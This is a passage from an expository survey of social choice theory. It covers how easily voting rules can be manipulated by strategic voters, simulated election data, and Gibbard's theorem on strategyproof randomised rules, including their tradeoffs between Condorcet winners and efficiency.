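| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 1,000 |
| Black | n − 1 | 1,000 |
| Veto | unlimited | unlimited |

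Maximin elects the candidate whose worst pairwise result is least bad. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Under veto, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest such votes wins. If everyone ranks a first and b second, and ties go to b and then a, one voter can elect a by vetoing b. Extra honest ballots never achieve this, because they veto neither a nor b.

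Borda has low leverage because every place on the ballot counts. If a voter prefers x to y, an honest ballot gives x at least one point more than y. With m candidates, a false ballot can give x at most m − 1 points more, so lying adds at most m − 2 points to x's margin over y. Casting m − 2 extra honest ballots would add at least as much. Under plurality, a false ballot can settle a close race between two candidates other than the voter's favourite, whereas extra honest ballots help only the favourite, who may be far behind.

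In large electorates, no Condorcet-consistent rule can match Borda on this measure. Suppose 50 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, another 50 rank them b, c, a, and another 50 rank them c, a, b. Whoever wins, one group gets its last choice. By symmetry, we can assume c wins, which is the first group's last choice. Now remove 49 members of that group. If the remaining member reports b, c, a, then 51 of the 101 voters rank b first, so b must win. This lie gets the voter their second choice, whereas voting honestly with the other 49 restored gets them their last. Berker and colleagues use this argument to prove a lower bound of (n − 1)/2 for every anonymous Condorcet-consistent rule when n is odd, and about n/3 when n is even.

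The argument applies to any anonymous rule that elects the majority's favourite when the voters submit only two different rankings, even if the rule is not fully Condorcet-consistent. It doesn't apply to Borda, which can reject the majority's favourite in such cases. If 51 voters rank a, b, c, d and 49 rank b, c, d, a, then b beats a by 249 points to 153, although a majority ranks a first. Black's rule avoids this by electing the Condorcet winner when there is one, but it loses Borda's low leverage, with n − 1 instead of m − 2.

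Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous rule that allows every candidate to win can improve on Borda's guarantee. If one limit on such a rule's leverage holds for all electorate sizes, that limit is at least m − 2. The researchers found the proof through repeated exchanges with the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol. The result requires that every candidate can win, because a rule that considers only three fixed candidates and uses Borda to choose among them has a leverage of 1, however many others stand.

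### Resistance and quality in simulated elections

Leverage describes the worst case, so a rule with low leverage may still offer frequent chances to lie. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, compared 54 rules by how often they can be manipulated and how often they elect the best candidate. They simulated elections with three candidates and gave each rule two scores:

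- Resistance is the share of elections in which no group of voters can elect a candidate they all prefer to the honest winner.
- Efficiency is the share of elections in which honest voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility.

They also measured how close the winner's total utility came to the highest possible, with similar results.

Their largest data source was the Politbarometer, a regular German survey in which people rate politicians. They treated the ratings as utilities and made an election from every set of three politicians in each of 610 surveys, which gave 126,637 elections. American survey data from presidential election years between 1972 and 2008 gave another 847. The other four sources were mathematical models, including impartial culture and two spatial models in which voters prefer candidates whose positions are closer to their own.

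The German data gave these scores, with random dictatorship included for comparison:

| Rule | Resistance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 100% | 51.8% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Instant runoff | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Maximin | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Black | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Approval | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Borda | 62.3% | 95.4% |
| Veto | 55.1% | 87.7% |
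| Range | 18.1% | 100% |

Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. Approval voting lets voters support as many candidates as they like. Range voting adds up voters' ratings, so with honest ballots it is perfectly efficient by construction. However, voters can often gain by exaggerating.

Condorcet-Hare does well on both efficiency and resistance to manipulation. Moving from it to approval voting gains 0.2 percentage points of efficiency but loses 26 points of resistance. Among the best rules, a small gain in efficiency therefore requires a large loss of resistance, but many familiar rules could be replaced by one that is better on both measures. Plurality, for instance, is worse than Condorcet-Hare on both.

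An example shows why instant runoff is so resistant to manipulation. Suppose 40 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, while 35 rank them b, c, a and 25 rank them c, b, a. Plurality elects a if everyone votes honestly, but the 60 voters who prefer b to a can elect b by all ranking b first. Instant runoff eliminates c and elects b on honest ballots. Candidate b has more than a third of the first places, so it cannot come last in the first count and always reaches the final. A majority prefers b to each rival, so b wins the final, and no group can elect a candidate it likes better by voting dishonestly.

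Adding a rule that the Condorcet winner must win does not make manipulation possible where it was impossible before, as long as any majority could already elect any candidate by coordinating its votes. Suppose a wins under the original rule and no group can elect a candidate it prefers by changing its votes. Then no majority prefers another candidate to a, or it would elect that candidate. If there are no pairwise ties, a is therefore the Condorcet winner and also wins under the new rule. Voters who prefer another candidate b to a are a minority, so they cannot make b the Condorcet winner. If they change their votes so that there is no Condorcet winner, the original rule applies, and they could not elect b under that rule.

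Black's rule can be more resistant to manipulation than Borda even though its leverage is much higher. The Condorcet requirement removes many opportunities to manipulate, but in the worst remaining cases one dishonest vote has the effect of far more honest votes than it would under Borda.

The results were similar for the American surveys, the spatial model with eight dimensions and a model in which every division of voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. Impartial culture gave more unusual results, with resistance close to zero for many rules. It also implies that candidates in large elections get almost equal numbers of first places, which seldom happens in real elections. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) had already found instant runoff the least vulnerable of eight rules, with Borda, approval and range among the most vulnerable.

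These scores measure opportunities for manipulation, and voters may not use all of them. The efficiency scores assume that voters vote honestly, which is least plausible under the rules they can manipulate most often.

### The winner after voters manipulate

*How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis et al., 2013) studies what happens when voters respond to their incentives. Everyone starts with an honest ballot. Voters then change their ballots one at a time, each choosing the change that gives them the best immediate result. The process stops if it reaches an equilibrium.

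Starting from honest ballots is important because it excludes the equilibrium in which everyone votes for a candidate they all hate. This is an equilibrium because no single voter can change the result.

Brânzei and colleagues judge the equilibrium winner by the score that candidate would get from honest ballots, and compare it with the highest honest score. The worst-case results differ sharply between rules:

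- Under plurality, the winner's honest score is at most one vote below the highest.
- Under veto, the same is true with three candidates. With four or more, the ratio between the highest honest score and the winner's can grow at least in proportion to m.
- Under Borda with four or more candidates, the ratio can grow at least in proportion to n.

Plurality does well because every change moves a vote from a losing candidate to one who then takes the lead. Leading candidates therefore never lose votes, and a single change is never enough for a candidate who starts two votes behind to catch up. In the earlier nine-voter example, the supporter of c switches to b, and b wins with the same honest score as a.

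But a good plurality score does not guarantee a good winner. In the example with 100 voters, no single voter can change the plurality result, so honest voting is an equilibrium. The winner, a, has the highest honest score, but 60 of the 100 voters rank a last. Those 60 could elect b by voting together, but the model does not allow coordinated changes.

Under veto, repeated manipulation can produce a terrible winner. For ten candidates, one example in the proof has 377 voters. The eventual winner is ranked last by 337 of them, while eight of the other candidates are each ranked last by only two voters. Voters keep moving their vetoes from the eventual winner to whoever is leading, until the better candidates have too many vetoes to win.

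The result for Borda is even worse in large electorates. With a fixed number of candidates, a ratio proportional to n means that the winner's honest score stays bounded as the electorate grows, so almost all voters honestly rank the winner last. This is consistent with Borda's low leverage, which limits what one lie can achieve when the other ballots stay fixed, because here many lies accumulate.

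These are worst cases, and the process may not reach an equilibrium. Brânzei and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a debatable measure of quality. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) considers total social welfare instead and concludes that this kind of repeated strategic voting improves it. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) examines how large the effect is on average under plurality. Voters can change the result only when the leading candidates are nearly tied, and the probability of a near-tie falls exponentially as the electorate grows, unless those candidates have equal expected support.

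## Which lotteries over candidates are strategyproof

Random dictatorship is immune to manipulation, but in the German survey data it elected the best candidate only about half the time. Other strategyproof rules also use chance, and some of them use more than voters' first choices. To say which rules are strategyproof, we first need to define when a voter prefers one lottery to another.

### How a voter compares lotteries

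Roy, Sadhukhan and Sen (2021), in *Recent Results on Strategy-Proofness of Random Social Choice Functions*, consider a voter who ranks a over b over c and faces these three lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| q | 60% | 35% | 5% | 95% |
| r | 40% | 50% | 10% | 90% |

The voter should prefer q to p, because q gives a higher chance of a and also a higher chance of a or b. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the ranking alone does not settle the choice between p and r, because r is better only if b's value is more than halfway from c's to a's.

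One lottery stochastically dominates another, for a given voter, if it gives at least as high a chance of electing the voter's favourite, at least as high a chance of electing one of the voter's top two, and so on down the ranking. This is equivalent to having at least as high an expected utility for all utilities that fit the ranking. With three candidates, we can write the expected utility, where u is the value of each candidate to the voter, as

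u(c) + [u(b) − u(c)] × (chance of a or b) + [u(a) − u(b)] × (chance of a).

Both brackets are positive, so a lottery that is at least as good on both chances has at least as high an expected utility. If it is worse on one chance, its expected utility is lower for utilities that make the bracket for that chance large and the other tiny. The same argument works for more candidates, with one bracket for each step down the ranking.

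A randomised rule is therefore strategyproof if and only if an honest ballot always gives the voter a lottery that stochastically dominates every lottery they could get by lying. This standard is strict, because a rule fails if a lie turns p into r, even though many voters would prefer p. Brandt (2017) notes in *Rolling the Dice* that a rule can count as manipulable because of contrived and very unlikely utilities.

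### A test that uses one swap

We do not need to check every possible lie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that it is enough to look at what happens when one voter swaps two neighbouring candidates on the ballot. Suppose the voter ranks x immediately above y and then puts y above x. A rule is strategyproof if and only if every such swap meets two conditions:

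- The chance of y does not fall.
- The chance of every third candidate stays the same.

Any chance that y gains must therefore come from x.

A strategyproof rule must meet these conditions because of how the swap affects the groups formed by the voter's top candidate, top two, top three and so on. The swap changes only one of these groups, replacing x with y. Every other group has the same members on both ballots, so its chance of containing the winner must also be the same. Otherwise a voter could gain by submitting whichever ballot gave the group a better chance. The chance of each candidate other than x and y therefore stays the same, and so does the combined chance of x and y. The chance of x cannot rise when x moves down, because a voter who prefers x would then gain from the swap, so the chance of y cannot fall.

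Conversely, suppose a rule meets both conditions. A voter can turn an honest ballot into any false one by a series of swaps, each moving a candidate above one the voter likes better. Each swap either leaves the lottery unchanged or shifts some chance from the better candidate to the worse one, so the voter never gains.

The ordinary Borda rule fails this test if it breaks ties at random. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. All three candidates have 2 points, so each wins with probability 1/3. If the second voter swaps c and b, b wins outright with 3 points. The probability that a wins falls from 1/3 to zero, although a has not moved on either ballot. The second voter gains from this lie if they like b almost as much as c.

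### Gibbard's theorem

All strategyproof rules can be built from two simple types. A unilateral rule uses only one voter's ballot, the same voter's in every profile. For example, it might elect that voter's first choice with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.4 and the third with probability 0.1. A duple rule has only two possible winners, the same two in every profile. A majority vote between a and b is one example. Some rules of each type are manipulable, such as a unilateral rule that elects the voter's last choice.

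By Gibbard's theorem, a randomised rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of strategyproof unilateral and duple rules. A mixture picks one of several rules with fixed probabilities and applies it to the ballots.

A mixture of strategyproof rules is also strategyproof, provided the weights do not depend on the ballots. An honest ballot maximizes the voter's expected utility under each component rule, so it also maximizes the weighted average of those utilities, which is the voter's expected utility under the mixture. A runoff between the two candidates with the most first-place votes violates the condition on weights and is manipulable, because voters can influence which two reach the final.

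It is harder to show that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of this kind. Gibbard examines how much chance moves from x to y when a voter swaps them. Suppose another voter also swaps two neighbouring candidates, but not x with y. At least one of x and y is not part of that other swap, so its chance does not change, and the first voter's swap moves the same amount of chance as before. This amount therefore depends only on the first voter's ballot and on which of the other voters prefer x to y. Gibbard then shows that it is the sum of two terms. One depends only on the first voter's ballot and produces a unilateral rule. The other depends only on how the voters order x and y, and produces a duple rule.

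The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows from this result. If a deterministic rule is a mixture, all its components must agree on the winner in each profile, so the rule is itself either duple or unilateral. If it is unilateral, strategyproofness requires it to elect the deciding voter's favourite among the possible winners.

The theorem assumes that voters rank the candidates without ties. If ties are allowed, a rule could let one voter name all their tied favourites and a second voter choose among them. Neither can gain by lying, but with three or more candidates this rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Gibbard considered this a minor exception, because the theorem still applies to the rule whenever no voter reports a tie. Much less is known about ballots that give each candidate a numerical score. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range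 Voting*, describe finding all the strategyproof rules for such ballots as an open problem.

### Rules that treat voters and candidates alike

Most elections need a rule that is anonymous and neutral. Barberà (1979) showed in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework* that every strategyproof rule with both properties is a mixture of a point-voting rule and a supporting-size rule.

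A point-voting rule draws one voter at random, with equal chances, and elects the candidate in place r on that voter's ballot with probability w(r). These probabilities add up to 1 and never increase as we go down the ballot. The chance that candidate x wins is

(1/n) × the sum of w(r) over all voters, where r is the place each voter gives to x.

A supporting-size rule draws two candidates at random, with equal chances for every pair. If j of the n voters prefer x to y, it elects x over y with probability s(j). This probability never falls as j rises, and s(j) + s(n − j) = 1, so that one of the two always wins. The chance that x wins is

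With m candidates, candidate x wins with probability 2/(m(m − 1)) times the sum of s(j) over all other candidates y, where j is the number of voters who prefer x to y.

This result follows from Gibbard's theorem. An anonymous and neutral rule does not change if we relabel the voters and candidates, so we can average its components over all relabellings. Averaging turns the unilateral rules into a point-voting rule, because only a candidate's place on the ballot can matter, and the duple rules into a supporting-size rule, because only the number of voters on each side can matter.

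Three of these rules are particularly important:

- Uniform random dictatorship draws one voter, with equal chances, and elects that voter's first choice. It is the point-voting rule with w(1) = 1.
- The randomised Borda rule elects each candidate with a probability proportional to their Borda score. We can imagine that each voter puts m − 1 tickets for their first choice into a hat, m − 2 for their second and so on, and that one ticket is then drawn. It is the point-voting rule with w(r) = 2(m − r)/(m(m − 1)).
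- The random-pair rule, also called the randomised Copeland rule, draws two candidates at random and elects the one a majority prefers, or tosses a coin if they tie. It is the supporting-size rule with s(j) = 1 when j is more than n/2, s(j) = 1/2 when j equals n/2, and s(j) = 0 otherwise. As Procaccia (2010) shows in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, each candidate's chance is proportional to their Copeland score.

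The randomised Borda rule is also a supporting-size rule, with s(j) = j/n. Drawing two candidates and one voter, then electing the candidate that voter prefers, gives the same chances as drawing a ticket. According to Brandt and colleagues, later authors rediscovered both the randomised Borda rule and the random-pair rule several times, apparently unaware of Barberà's work.

### The three rules on one profile

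Brandt uses a profile in which three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The table shows the outcome for each of the six ballots that one of the first three voters could submit while the others vote honestly. Each cell gives the chances of winning for a, b and c, in that order.

| Ballot | Uniform random dictatorship | Randomised Borda | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 3/5, 2/5, 0 | 6/15, 7/15, 2/15 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
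| a, c, b | 3/5, 2/5, 0 | 6/15, 6/15, 3/15 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| b, a, c | 2/5, 3/5, 0 | 5/15, 8/15, 2/15 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 |
| b, c, a | 2/5, 3/5, 0 | 4/15, 8/15, 3/15 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| c, a, b | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 5/15, 6/15, 4/15 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| c, b, a | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 4/15, 7/15, 4/15 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

In every column, the honest ballot gives at least as high a chance of electing a, and of electing either a or b, as any other ballot. The honest lottery therefore stochastically dominates the others, so this voter cannot gain by lying, whatever their exact utilities.

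Under the ordinary Borda rule, b beats a by 7 points to 6. If the voter reports a, c, b, then a and b tie on 6 points, and a wins if the tie-break favours a. Under the randomised Borda rule, the same lie moves a probability of 1/15 from b to c, the voter's last choice. It doesn't change a's chance of winning, so the voter gains nothing by lying.

The two rules also differ in the quality of their winners in the honest row. Every voter prefers b to c, so c is Pareto-dominated, yet the randomised Borda rule elects c with probability 2/15. The random-pair rule never elects c here, but it can elect a dominated candidate in other profiles. For example, if every voter ranks four candidates in the order a, b, c, d, it elects c whenever it draws c and d.

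### The random dictatorship theorem

A rule is ex post efficient if it never elects a dominated candidate. With at least three candidates, the only strategyproof rules that are also ex post efficient are random dictatorships. These pick one voter at random, with fixed probabilities that need not be equal, and elect that voter's first choice. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein.

The proof starts from the fact that any strategyproof rule is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. If the mixture is ex post efficient, every rule in it must be too.

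- No component can be a duple rule. If its two possible winners are x and y, it must elect one of them even when every voter prefers a third candidate to both.
- A unilateral component must always elect its voter's first choice. Suppose it sometimes elects y although the voter prefers x. If we change the other ballots so that everyone prefers x to y, y still has the same chance, because the rule ignores those ballots. But y is now dominated.

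Roy and colleagues state the theorem with a weaker condition, unanimity, which requires that a candidate win with certainty if every voter ranks them first. A duple rule fails this condition when everyone's favourite is a third candidate. A unilateral rule meets it only if it always elects its voter's first choice, because its result depends on that voter's ballot alone and so must be the same whether or not the other voters agree.

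No strategyproof rule for at least three voters and three candidates is Condorcet-consistent, even if it uses chance. A candidate whom every voter ranks first is a Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule is unanimous. A rule that is both unanimous and strategyproof must be a random dictatorship, but with three or more voters, a random dictatorship can elect a candidate other than the Condorcet winner.

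The theorem also rules out using chance only to settle close elections. Under uniform random dictatorship, a candidate ranked first by 90% of voters still loses one time in ten. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barberà, 1977) proved that a unanimous rule that leaves little to chance must be manipulable or dictatorial.

Even a lottery that never elects a dominated candidate can be worse for everyone than another lottery. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. Each gives their first choice a value of 1, b a value of 0.9 and their last choice a value of 0. Uniform random dictatorship tosses a coin between a and c, which is worth 0.5 to each voter on average. Electing b for certain would be worth 0.9 to both. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule for three or more candidates must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never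 chooses a lottery that is worse for everyone than another.

### A rich class or a poor one

Theorists disagree about whether these results are encouraging. Gibbard called his own examples of strategyproof lotteries "unattractive" and described all mixtures of unilateral and duple rules as "grossly defective" ways to make community decisions. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, writes that the rules are either indecisive or unfair.

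Barberà was more optimistic. As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe his view, the class of strategyproof lotteries is quite rich and contains many arguably reasonable rules, whereas a dictatorship is clearly unreasonable. Roy and colleagues also call the class large and say many of its rules have ethically attractive features. Brandt considers Gibbard's 1977 result much more positive than the theorem for rules without chance, because uniform random dictatorship gives every voter the same influence.

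A designer can choose any decreasing list of weights for a point-voting rule and almost any response to the size of a majority for a supporting-size rule, and can then mix the two. The resulting rule treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, which no strategyproof rule without chance can do when there are three or more candidates. But it still can't reliably choose an obvious compromise.

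For example, suppose 99 voters choose among four candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | a | d | b | c |
| 33 | b | d | c | a |
| 33 | c | d | a | b |

The compromise candidate, d, beats each of the others by 66 to 33 and has 198 Borda points to their 132 each. Uniform random dictatorship never elects d, because no voter ranks d first. The randomised Borda rule elects d with probability 1/3, and the random-pair rule does so with probability 1/2.

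The random dictatorship theorem shows that this weakness is hard to avoid. A strategyproof rule that gives a candidate like d any chance must sometimes use something other than a voter's first choice, so it is not a random dictatorship. The theorem then implies that the rule gives a dominated candidate a chance in some other profile.

### Whether chance should decide an election

Many people would object to any of these rules because they leave the result to chance. Aziz (2020) acknowledges a natural aversion to basing important decisions on a coin toss. Brandt thinks electing a political leader by lottery would probably be controversial, while choosing a restaurant or party music that way seems quite natural. How often the decision is repeated and how much chance the rule involves also matter. The rules above involve a lot of chance. With three or more candidates, the randomised Borda and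 random-pair rules never make any candidate certain to win, and uniform random dictatorship does so only when all voters have the same favourite.

A lottery can also elect a candidate whom most voters oppose. If two of three voters prefer a to b, a majority vote elects a and satisfies 2/3 of the voters. Random dictatorship elects a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, so it satisfies only 5/9 of the voters on average. But it gives the minority some chance of getting its way, whereas under majority rule a permanent minority might lose every time.

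Defenders of lotteries reply that chance can be a fair way to choose between equal claims. Even ordinary elections sometimes need chance to break a tie without favouring a voter or a candidate. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) discusses school places and argues that when people have equal claims to something they cannot all have, an equal chance can stand in for the equal claim. Saunders (2010) applies a similar idea to voting in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. On this view, drawing one ballot at random is democratic and egalitarian because every voter has an equal chance to influence the outcome, even though it does not follow the majority.

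This reply supports uniform random dictatorship, which draws among voters, better than the random-pair rule, which draws among candidates. Two candidates may have very unequal claims to office if nearly every voter prefers one to the other. The reply is open to dispute even when the draw is among voters. If 60 people want a and 40 want b, we could say that 60 equal claims outweigh 40, so a should win. Some philosophers also doubt that fairness requires a lottery even when the claims are exactly equal.

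The case for chance is stronger when there are many seats to fill. Amar (1984) proposed to elect legislators by drawing one ballot in each district, so that a candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning. Suppose one party has 60% support in each of 400 districts and another has 40%. The larger party would win all 400 seats under plurality, but under Amar's proposal it would win 240 on average, and between 220 and 260 about 95% of the time. The randomness largely averages out across the legislature, although it still decides who represents each district.

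Aziz suggests that lotteries may be especially useful as a way to share time or a budget. A candidate with a probability of 60% then gets 60% of the time or money, and the group doesn't need a draw. This works for a festival budget, but not for an office that only one person can hold.

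## What strategyproof lotteries lose in majority support, scores and efficiency

With at least three voters and three candidates, no strategyproof lottery always elects the Condorcet winner, and only random dictatorships never elect a Pareto-dominated candidate. But a rule that elected the Condorcet winner 99% of the time, or a dominated candidate only once in a million elections, might be good enough, so theorists have worked out how close a strategyproof rule can come to each ideal.

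### Why the Condorcet winner cannot always win

The random dictatorship theorem already rules out Condorcet-consistency, but Brandt and colleagues also give a direct proof that needs only two profiles:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | b, c, a | c, a, b |
| 2 | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b |

In profile 1, c beats both a and b by two votes to one. A Condorcet-consistent rule must elect c, so a has no chance. Profile 2 differs only in that the first voter has swapped b and c, which produces a majority cycle. Under a strategyproof rule, this swap cannot affect a's chance, so a has no chance in profile 2 either. The same argument with the second voter's ballot shows that b has no chance in the cycle, and with the third voter's ballot that c has none, which is impossible because one of the three must win.

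The proof needs three voters. With two, a Condorcet winner must be both voters' favourite, so a random dictatorship always elects that candidate. The proof also needs a profile without a Condorcet winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) explains that always electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof if every profile has one and the number of voters is odd.

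### The best possible guarantee

The random-pair rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever it draws that candidate, which happens with probability 2/m. In Burlington, with only the three serious candidates on the ballot, it would have elected Montroll with probability 2/3 and Kiss with probability 1/3.

Brandt and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule for three or more voters can guarantee the Condorcet winner a chance greater than 2/m. Suppose some strategyproof rule guarantees a chance of α. If we relabel the voters and candidates at random before applying it, we get an anonymous and neutral rule that is still strategyproof and still guarantees α. By Barberà's theorem, this rule is a mixture of a supporting-size rule and a point-voting rule, so it is enough to show that neither type can guarantee more than 2/m.

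For supporting-size rules this is immediate, because a candidate can win only as one of the two in the draw. Point-voting rules use only a candidate's places on the ballots, which causes a different problem. Suppose three voters rank five candidates:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d | e |
| 2 | a | b | c | d | e |
| 3 | c | d | b | e | a |

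The Condorcet winner is a. Only four places on the three ballots are above b, so we can rearrange the other four candidates to put each of them above b exactly once. Then b beats everyone by two votes to one and becomes the Condorcet winner, although its positions on the ballots are unchanged. We can do the same for c. Under a point-voting rule, a candidate's chance depends only on its positions, so in the original profile a, b and c must each get at least the chance the rule guarantees a Condorcet winner. That guarantee is therefore at most 1/3, while the random-pair rule guarantees 2/5. For any number of candidates m, at least half of them can be in this situation in the same profile, and a point-voting rule always guarantees less than 2/m.

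An anonymous and neutral rule can therefore reach 2/m only if it is a pure supporting-size rule that follows the majority in every pair, however narrow the margin. The random-pair rule is the only one that does this. Other rules can reach the bound if we drop neutrality. For example, we could arrange the candidates in a circle and hold a majority vote between a randomly drawn pair of neighbours. This works because each candidate still takes part with probability 2/m.

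Drawing lots among all m candidates gives the Condorcet winner a 1/m chance of winning, so the best strategyproof rule only doubles the chance we can get without ballots. With four candidates and 1,001 voters, the randomised Borda rule guarantees the Condorcet winner a 25.02% chance, barely better than the 25% from drawing lots. Under uniform random dictatorship with four or more candidates, the Condorcet winner may have no chance, because they may be nobody's first choice.

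### Nearly efficient rules are nearly random dictatorships

Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem assumes that dominated candidates never win, so it doesn't rule out an attractive strategyproof rule that elects them with a probability of, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Brandt and colleagues closed this gap with a continuous version of the theorem.

Let β be the highest chance that a strategyproof rule gives any one dominated candidate in any profile. With three or more candidates, the rule must be a mixture that uses a random dictatorship with probability at least

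1 − mβ

and some other strategyproof rule the rest of the time. If there are five candidates and β is 1%, the rule is a random dictatorship at least 95% of the time. If β is zero, we get Gibbard's theorem back.

To find a rule's random-dictatorship share, we first find, for each voter, the smallest amount of probability that swapping their top two candidates ever moves. The share is the sum of these amounts. Under uniform random dictatorship with n voters, each swap moves 1/n, so the share is 1. Under the random-pair rule, a swap often changes nothing, so the share is zero. The randomised Borda rule with m candidates has a share of 2/(m(m − 1)), which is 1/6 for four candidates.

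The proof separates the random-dictatorship share, γ, from the rest of the rule. The main step shows that the rest must give some dominated candidate a chance of at least 1/m in some profile. The whole rule then gives that candidate a chance of at least (1 − γ)/m. Since this cannot exceed β, γ is at least 1 − mβ.

Suppose every voter ranks x first and y last. Under a supporting-size rule, x wins with probability 2s(n)/m and y with probability 2s(0)/m. Because s(n) + s(0) = 1, x or y wins with probability 2/m. The other m − 2 candidates share the remaining (m − 2)/m, so at least one of them wins with probability at least 1/m, although every voter prefers x.

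Rules that use one voter's ballot are harder to handle, because averaging over relabellings can create a random-dictatorship share. Brandt and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for three voters and three candidates that bars each voter from electing a different candidate. The rule draws a voter and elects that voter's favourite among the other two candidates. Its random-dictatorship share is zero, because a voter who ranks the barred candidate first can swap it with the second choice without changing the result. Averaging turns this into a point-voting rule with w(1) = 2/3 and w(2) = 1/3, and a third of that rule is uniform random dictatorship. The full proof avoids this problem with a longer construction. The example also illustrates the 1/m bound. If all three voters rank a, b, c, the voter who cannot elect a elects b, so b wins with probability 1/3 despite being dominated.

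Any move away from random dictatorship therefore loses at least as much efficiency as a move towards drawing lots. With four or more candidates, the only anonymous rules that lose just this minimum are mixtures of uniform random dictatorship and drawing lots, which are not a very attractive alternative.

### The tradeoff between majority support and efficiency

The Condorcet and efficiency guarantees also conflict with each other. In the earlier example with 99 voters, the compromise candidate, d, is second on every ballot and beats a, b and c. Now suppose all 99 voters rank a first and d second. Everyone prefers a to d, so d is dominated, but strategyproof rules have little room to respond:

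- A point-voting rule gives d the same chance as before, since d is still second on every ballot.
- A supporting-size rule gives d at least two-thirds of the earlier chance, since d loses to a but still beats b and c, now unanimously.

So any anonymous and neutral strategyproof rule that gives the compromise candidate a good chance in the first profile must also give a dominated candidate at least two-thirds of that chance in the second. The averaging argument extends this to all strategyproof rules. With m candidates, the fraction is (m − 2)/(m − 1). If a rule guarantees the Condorcet winner a chance of α, then

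β ≥ α(m − 2)/(m − 1).

Brandt and colleagues prove this for at least four candidates and five voters. The result does not hold for three candidates, because a Condorcet winner is then ranked first on at least one ballot. With n voters, uniform random dictatorship therefore elects the Condorcet winner with probability at least 1/n, and it never elects a dominated candidate. But a probability of 1/n is negligible in a large electorate.

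The table shows what the random-pair rule achieves:

| Candidates | Condorcet winner's chance | Dominated candidate's highest chance | Second figure divided by first | Each candidate's chance by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 3/10 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 8/45 | 8/9 | 1/10 |

With four or more candidates, a designer can choose any point on the frontier by tossing a weighted coin between uniform random dictatorship and the random-pair rule. No other anonymous and neutral strategyproof rules lie on it. For four candidates and a large electorate, the options include:

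| Rule | Condorcet winner's guaranteed chance | Dominated candidate's highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 0% | 0% |
| 70% random dictatorship, 30% random pair | 15% | 10% |
| 25% random dictatorship, 75% random pair | 37.5% | 25% |
| Random pair | 50% | 33.3% |
| Drawing lots | 25% | 25% |
| Randomised Borda | just over 25% | 33.3% |

The randomised Borda rule does poorly here. It has the same worst case for dominated candidates as the random-pair rule, but it guarantees the Condorcet winner only about half the probability of winning.

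The frontier gets worse as the number of candidates grows. Suppose there are ten candidates and no dominated candidate may have more than the 10% chance they would get in a random draw. The Condorcet winner can then be guaranteed at most an 11.25% chance, only 1.25 percentage points more than in a random draw.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the random-pair rule because β does not depend on how bad the dominated candidate is. The rule's worst case for β is a profile in which a dominated candidate is everyone's second choice. The rule never elects everyone's last choice, whereas a draw by lot elects that candidate as often as any other. The random-pair rule is the only anonymous, neutral and strategyproof rule that never elects a candidate who loses every pairwise vote.

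### How close a lottery can come to familiar scores

Scores give a more gradual measure of quality. Procaccia divides the winner's expected score by the highest score in the profile and takes the lowest ratio over all profiles. A ratio of 1 would mean that the rule always elects a candidate with the highest score.

For plurality scores, consider uniform random dictatorship. Suppose the leader has a share t of the first places. Each candidate wins with a probability equal to their share, so the winner's expected share is the sum of the squares of all the shares. This is smallest when the other m − 1 candidates split the remaining 1 − t equally. Dividing by the leader's share gives a ratio of

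t + (1 − t)²/((m − 1)t).

The ratio is lowest when t = 1/√m, where it equals 2/(√m + 1). With nine candidates, the worst case occurs when the leader has a third of the first-place votes and the other eight have a twelfth each. The winner's expected share is then 1/6, half the leader's share.

No strategyproof rule can do much better. Procaccia's proof constructs a bad profile for any given rule, which by Gibbard's theorem is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. With 100 candidates and 100 voters, it works as follows:

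1. Choose ten candidates who rarely appear in the duple rules. We can always find ten such that a duple rule from the mixture includes any of them at most 20% of the time.
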